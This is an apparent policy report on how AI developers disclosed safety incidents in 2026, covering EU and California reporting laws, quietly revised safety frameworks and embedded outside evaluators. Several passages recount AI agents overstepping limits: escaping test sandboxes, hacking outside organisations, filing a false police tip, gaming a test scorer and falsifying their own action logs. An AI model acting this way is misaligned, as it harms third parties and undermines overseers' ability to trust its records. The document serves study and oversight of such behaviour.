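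The government caused some of the later delay. A staff member read the email on 11 September, but the agency did not tell Australia's cyber intelligence service until the 15th or ask OpenAI for details until the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but it apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Ministers released the email, and Australia said it would investigate whether the access had broken the law. Yet the known harm was limited. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Much of the criticism concerned how and when OpenAI had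 told the government.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A year earlier, a reporter's question had also preceded Google's public comment on Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card. The outside lab's role may have complicated disclosure, since Google was not running the test.

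During tests that summer, Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this and published what Fischer and Presta call a comprehensive report on the model's behaviour. On 9 October it published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about Claude's actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

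In one of these cases, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An organisation affected by an incident may still fault a company for being slow, even when the company reports the incident itself.

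### The European Commission's inquiries

By 6 December 2026 the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. Such an investigation can end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

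In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, was asking the two companies questions but had not formally accused either of breaking the law. Some reports made the inquiries sound more advanced. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that month that the EU was "investigating" the companies.

The questions were part of a wider exercise. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Stanciuc dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents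 to October, so the October requests may have been a second round.

Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the incidents, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents during research.

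It is unclear whether Google faced the same inquiries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not say who had received the August requests. Euractiv asked Google and four other developers whether they had received one, but none had replied by the time it published its article, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, so Google could easily have been among them. But Bloomberg's December report of possible formal investigations named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

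If the Commission takes no action against Google, other developers might conclude that they are better off saying little. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents and offered documents, and both may now face formal investigations. But the Commission may have better reasons to treat the cases differently, such as the outside lab's part in the Gemini test. The Gemini incident also seems to have become public later. Borak's August article mentioned hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none involving Google's.

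### Costs of disclosure and costs of delay

OpenAI's three incidents can be roughly compared because the company handled them differently within a few months. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and Hugging Face's chief executive defended OpenAI's intentions. It waited about four weeks to tell Australia, then had to apologise and faced a legal inquiry. It said nothing about the wiki until others exposed it, and a senator cited the episode as evidence that OpenAI's earlier disclosures had been incomplete.

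The comparison suggests that delay itself hurts developers, but the cases differ in other ways. Hugging Face does business with AI developers, and OpenAI gave it special access to its models for security work. A government responsible for health data has less reason to be friendly. The later incidents also came to light after politicians had lost patience with OpenAI.

Disclosure also had drawbacks. OpenAI's answers to Congress drew attention to its security errors, and Anthropic's blackmail test led to weeks of unflattering headlines about the company. Neither company could have avoided all criticism by being faster or more thorough. As in the economic models of disclosure, companies weigh the harm from publishing against the harm from staying silent.

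How much a company risks by concealing an incident also depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a company would lose 10 points of reputation if it published an incident, 30 if it concealed the incident and someone found out, and none if nobody did. A company that cared only about its reputation would publish if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three, because at that chance the expected loss from concealment is also 10 points (30 × 1/3). If outsiders became better at finding incidents, the company would disclose more, even if disclosure hurt its reputation as much as before.

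In 2026 outsiders were fairly good at discovering incidents themselves. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, researchers found the posts on the wiki, and a newspaper learned about Gemini. By contrast, Australia learned of the June access because OpenAI searched its old records and disclosed it. The Philadelphia police had seen the false tip only as spam.

Incidents that companies concealed successfully are missing from the public record. The known cases show that getting caught harms a company, but they can't show how often concealment succeeds. If nine out of ten concealed incidents never came out, concealment might do companies little harm on average, even though every known case ended badly.

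### Customers, valuation and regulation

None of these accounts measures how many customers a developer lost by publishing bad news. OpenAI's technical report says that the Hugging Face attack did not affect customer data or the availability of its products, but customers may still have minded. A study could compare sales before and after an announcement with those of a competitor that had nothing to announce. Even then, researchers would struggle to tell whether customers were reacting to the disclosure or to the incident, because customers usually learn of both at once.

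Anthropic's valuation is only a crude measure of how publishing bad news affected the company. Goldman described it as a $60 billion company just after the blackmail headlines, and investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025. The headlines clearly did not ruin it, but demand for AI was growing quickly, and the company might have been worth more or less had it never published the test.

OpenAI reported expense and delays after the Hugging Face attack. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week halt to developing and testing its advanced models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also said tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of this came from fixing a dangerous weakness, so a company that fixed the weakness but kept the attack secret would have faced much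 of the same expense and delay, although public scrutiny may have made OpenAI do more.

Regulatory burdens are easier to see, but they don't fall only on companies that disclose. More than 30 developers had to answer the Commission's questions in August. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to new controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. A developer that reports an accident may therefore bring new obligations on its competitors as well as itself, which makes reporting less of a competitive disadvantage. A formal European investigation would be different, because the companies investigated would pay the legal costs and any fine themselves.

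## Do legal reporting duties make safety reports more accurate?

California and the European Union now require large AI developers to report on safety, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The laws make it riskier for a developer to release a powerful model without a report, or to lie in one, but there is little evidence so far that they have made reports more accurate. Developers still write the policies that the laws enforce, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate, vaguer policy for legal purposes. The incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026 may also fall outside the legal definitions of what a developer must report.

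### What each law requires

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as covering safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice rely more on a regulator, the AI Office, which receives documents that the public never sees.

| Law | What the developer publishes | What it sends to an authority | Outside checks |
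|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
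| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and of model reports, where the risks call for them | The full framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents | The AI Office can test models itself |

The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

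SB 53 is the only one of the state laws already in force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the day they release a new frontier model, and they can do so in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

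A developer can remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

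New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

California's $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's yearly revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $600 million.

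In the economic argument for voluntary disclosure, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is bad only if sellers cannot lie. SB 53 helps to meet that condition. It also limits silence by requiring large developers to summarise the results of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, but not the results of other tests. If a developer runs five tests of the same danger and its framework calls for only one, it can leave out the other four, provided that the summary isn't misleading.

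A developer also decides, in its own framework, when it has changed a model enough to need a new report. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, that its safety tests of the older model still applied. Google later said it had also run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. If so, people used the model for a week before Google published its card.

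### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the disagreement was about how to read a table.

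The table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangers of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in another. For a model with "High" skill in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop the model from deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging its work. The safeguards column sets no further condition.

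In the dangers column, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI holds that the safeguard responds to this particular danger, so it applies only to models that have both abilities. The Midas Project holds that a "High" rating is enough for the safeguard to apply.

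Another entry in the framework can be read both ways. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has "High or Critical capabilities" in any main category. The requirement could cover every such model, or only those that are also highly autonomous.

OpenAI gave its interpretation in the system card it published with the model on 5 February. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and promised to clarify it in future versions. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It was already monitoring the model's use inside the company, but with a delay, and it said this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

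Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Long before the dispute, at least one outside reader had interpreted it as the critics did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a "High" cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably".

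The system card's evidence on whether the model was autonomous is mixed. The US government's testing centre saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that its tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular gave the model a set of attacks that required planning over many stages, and the model completed none of them. OpenAI's definition is also demanding, because the model must be able to carry out something like an entire cyberattack alone.

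OpenAI rated the model "High" for hacking because it could not rule that level out. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it was less cautious there, relying on substitute tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked the ability.

If OpenAI's reading of its ambiguous framework was reasonable and sincere, its public statement that it had complied would be lawful even if a court later disagreed with that reading. But SB 53 has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

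No court seems likely to do so soon. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have been published since. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". He asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved later models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

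Several experts also thought these models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the wording was debatable. A model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it rewrote the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

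### Clearer promises or vaguer ones

SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside evaluators and internal use, but the law sets almost no minimum for what the company promises. A developer that writes "we monitor all internal use" can break the law by missing a week of monitoring, but it would be very unlikely to break it if it had written "we monitor internal use as appropriate".

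Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one policy to comply with the law and another that they call their main approach to safety. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The company names this document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the new document dealt with specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The two policies describe dangerous cybersecurity skills in almost the same words but attach different consequences to them.

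| What the model can do | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": specified standards for security, for preventing misuse and, for large-scale internal use, for preventing misalignment | "Tier 2": no specific safeguards |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no specific safeguards |

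In the legal document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which OpenAI itself decides. The Midas Project would have found it much harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking these promises. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but her July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

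California's ban on misleading statements covers whatever a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so it also limits what a company can say in a voluntary policy that is separate from its legally required one. Having two policies may also be better than having one, because OpenAI might have removed the most ambitious promises from its Preparedness Framework if every promise in it could lead to a fine.

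Precise promises did not work well before the law either. A week after xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, according to Gallagher. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI dropped the 50% figure in June 2026. By then, exceeding it could have led to a fine.

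These three companies' legal commitments are vaguer than they could have been, but the law may not be the reason. Anthropic had been loosening its main policy since 2024 and blamed competition and unreliable tests. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also led OpenAI to publicly admit that its wording was unclear and promise to fix it.

### Silent revisions since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. The EU code requires developers to record how and why the framework changed in a change log and to send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

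Zhu's study of silent revisions found no improvement after the California rule took effect. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes (92 of 153) in the three revisions before January 2026 for which they published an account. In the five revisions after that date, they failed to do so for 67% (160 of 239). Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to show what effect the law had.

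The two groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell.

A company can comply with the justification rule without telling readers much. For example, it can explain that it simplified a policy to reflect experience and not mention which promises it removed. SB 53 also does not define "material modification."

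Zhu's proposed remedy, a compulsory list of every material change and its direction, would close this gap. A developer that left a weakened promise off the list would break a specific rule. The AI Office could already make such a list itself, because it receives each version from companies that follow the code.

The proposal would take companies little effort, since they already know what they changed. But it would not stop them from weakening their promises, and Zhu acknowledges that they could comply with its wording but not its purpose.

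### Incidents the laws may not cover

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
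- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No one is known to have died or been injured in the 2026 incidents, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of event could apply. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw. A lawyer could argue that the models escaped without deceiving anyone, or that one company's stolen test answers do not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

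*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack fell outside SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

A wider definition would have mattered in some cases. OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face would have met a 15-day deadline like California's, but its four-week delay in telling the Australian government would have missed it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have left even less time to investigate before reporting. However, SB 53 reports go to the state, so the public would not have learned anything sooner.

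The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and a model that exposed Europeans' private data could cause such an incident without injuring anyone. The code of practice also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in California's definition.

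The AI Act may still not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had meant to keep its test in a closed environment, but the models reached the internet. One of them was unreleased, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had just gone on sale. The Commission has not said publicly whether it considers the attack a serious incident.

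These definitions also affect how accurate reports are likely to be. If a developer must first decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", reporting the event amounts to admitting that it does. A rule that covered every unauthorised entry into someone else's system would let a company report the facts without that admission, but regulators would receive many more minor reports.

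### Costs, paperwork and large companies' advantage

In 2025, OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and argued in a letter to Governor Newsom that small companies should not bear burdens meant for large ones. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reversed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

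The attack may have changed OpenAI's mind about regulation, but the company also had commercial reasons to support it. It had just made expensive monitoring compulsory for its own most capable models, and a law would make its competitors pay for the same monitoring. Supporting regulation could also reassure officials and investors. The proposal mainly covered what developers should monitor, with little on what they should publish. Better monitoring could still make reports more complete, because developers would notice more that they could report.

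The objection about small companies has limited force against SB 53 as it stands, because a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts with each new model, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. A duty to monitor every training run would cost much more. If California exempted small developers from that duty, it would protect competition but leave some powerful models unmonitored.

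Gallagher objects that the law produces documents written for compliance. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Audits like those in Illinois would therefore achieve little unless someone other than the company wrote the standards. She points to American accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator supervises the board.

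According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength rather than a weakness, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards. A detailed rule could also make reports less useful if it required developers to keep running tests that every new model passes.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 for the evidence it produces but accept that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they write that California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle information about incidents. They also want the state to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to build up independent testing.

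Requiring more detail in frameworks would address much of the complaint that they are vague. However, the Carnegie report's contributors have some stake in the outcome. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, now works for OpenAI.

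The two sides partly disagree about what SB 53's first year can prove. Before the bill passed, an analysis for the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. Poor results from a weak law are little evidence of what a stronger one would do. The EU will provide a better test, because the AI Office can demand documents, examine models and impose much larger fines, but it has had those powers only since August.

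### Reports that only governments see

Much of what developers must report under these laws never reaches the public. In California, they send the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both from public records requests, according to AGORA's text. Staff who assess these risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and their employers must not punish them for it.

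From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Readers might learn that developers reported four incidents, but not which companies were responsible or whether their system cards had mentioned the incidents.

Confidentiality may make these private reports more candid, because a frank account is less likely to lead to bad press or a lawsuit. The ban on misleading statements should also apply to these reports, since it isn't limited to public statements. The drawback of confidentiality is that a developer could give the state a worrying account and the public a reassuring one, and only officials could compare the two.

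US federal testing before release is even more secretive. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking skills and used it to find new flaws in real software. The public knows this from a short passage in OpenAI's system card, which gave no scores from CAISI's tests. The passage gave more detail about the British government's AI Security Institute, whose testers found a way past one of OpenAI's filters in about ten hours. The method worked on roughly 78% of forbidden requests when they allowed up to 200 tries each.

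In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration has declined to describe the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government tests for, what counts as failure, or whether it has ever found a developer's public report misleading.

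This testing could still make models safer. CAISI planned to pass on the flaws it found so that the software's makers could fix them, and a developer might correct a problem before release without disclosing it. But the testing cannot make public reports more accurate unless someone publishes the results or requires the developer to correct its account.

Federal rules could also displace public reporting. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict, even if the state receives no reports. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress did so, developers in the United States would no longer have a legal duty to publish a framework, while the government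 could continue testing their models privately.

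## Can outside evaluators correct what developers report?

Outside evaluators have already corrected developers' accounts in small but useful ways. In 2026 METR found a miscounted survey answer in one Anthropic risk report and argued that the wording of another could have been more informative. By the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. But the developers still decide what evaluators see and can remove evidence before publication, so readers often have to take the conclusions on trust.

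Outside evaluators can run tests the developer did not choose, examine results it did not publish, and write an account it cannot change. Access to unpublished results matters most for detecting selective reporting. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes only the best result, an evaluator who has seen all five will notice.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support it. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially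 speeding up AI research before it could do all of the work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see its original objections.

The next dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested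 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody could have made this correction from the public report alone. A law against false statements would probably not have helped either, since the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible. But METR published its review in November, after Anthropic had released newer models.

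### The agreements of late 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

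Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

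OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Ongoing access for six people. Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
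| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check four claims, such as that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight | Six people for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the chosen run and agreed access |
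| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers for this work, though they accept free computing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can ask any of its four assessors to delay publication.

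*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo Research that describes a further restriction. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If the logs didn't show it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said.

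Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

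OpenAI's agreements appear to have produced no published findings by early December, when Transluce's staff were due to start. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, both from work that began in August, before Anthropic announced the closer access.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's larger November report is the best test so far of what readers gain from an evaluator inside a company. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find problems. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before late 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3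 would not have surprised them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

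The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets METR tell readers that evidence is missing. In economic models of disclosure, buyers think less of a silent seller only if they know the seller has something to disclose. Readers still cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion as METR from the missing evidence. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is more independent and at least as competent.

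METR's access was also incomplete. According to Brinsa, it worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it cooperated more than METR had expected.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what its agents had done. They were Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

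METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public much more information about the attack on Hugging Face than OpenAI's early statements did. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been working on a cybersecurity test whose tasks were mistakenly impossible to complete. They tried to trick the program that scored the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

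The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The falsifications were aimed at the scorer, with no sign that they targeted human investigators. But developers and evaluators rely on such transcripts to find out what a model did, so even full access to them may not be enough in future.

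The three investigators neither confirmed nor disputed OpenAI's own report. They did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI's report also drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent. The scope also excluded how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix, where the company had the most reason to defend itself.

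OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it. The investigators also lacked records of a small part of the agents' activity. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although those AI analysts were often unreliable.

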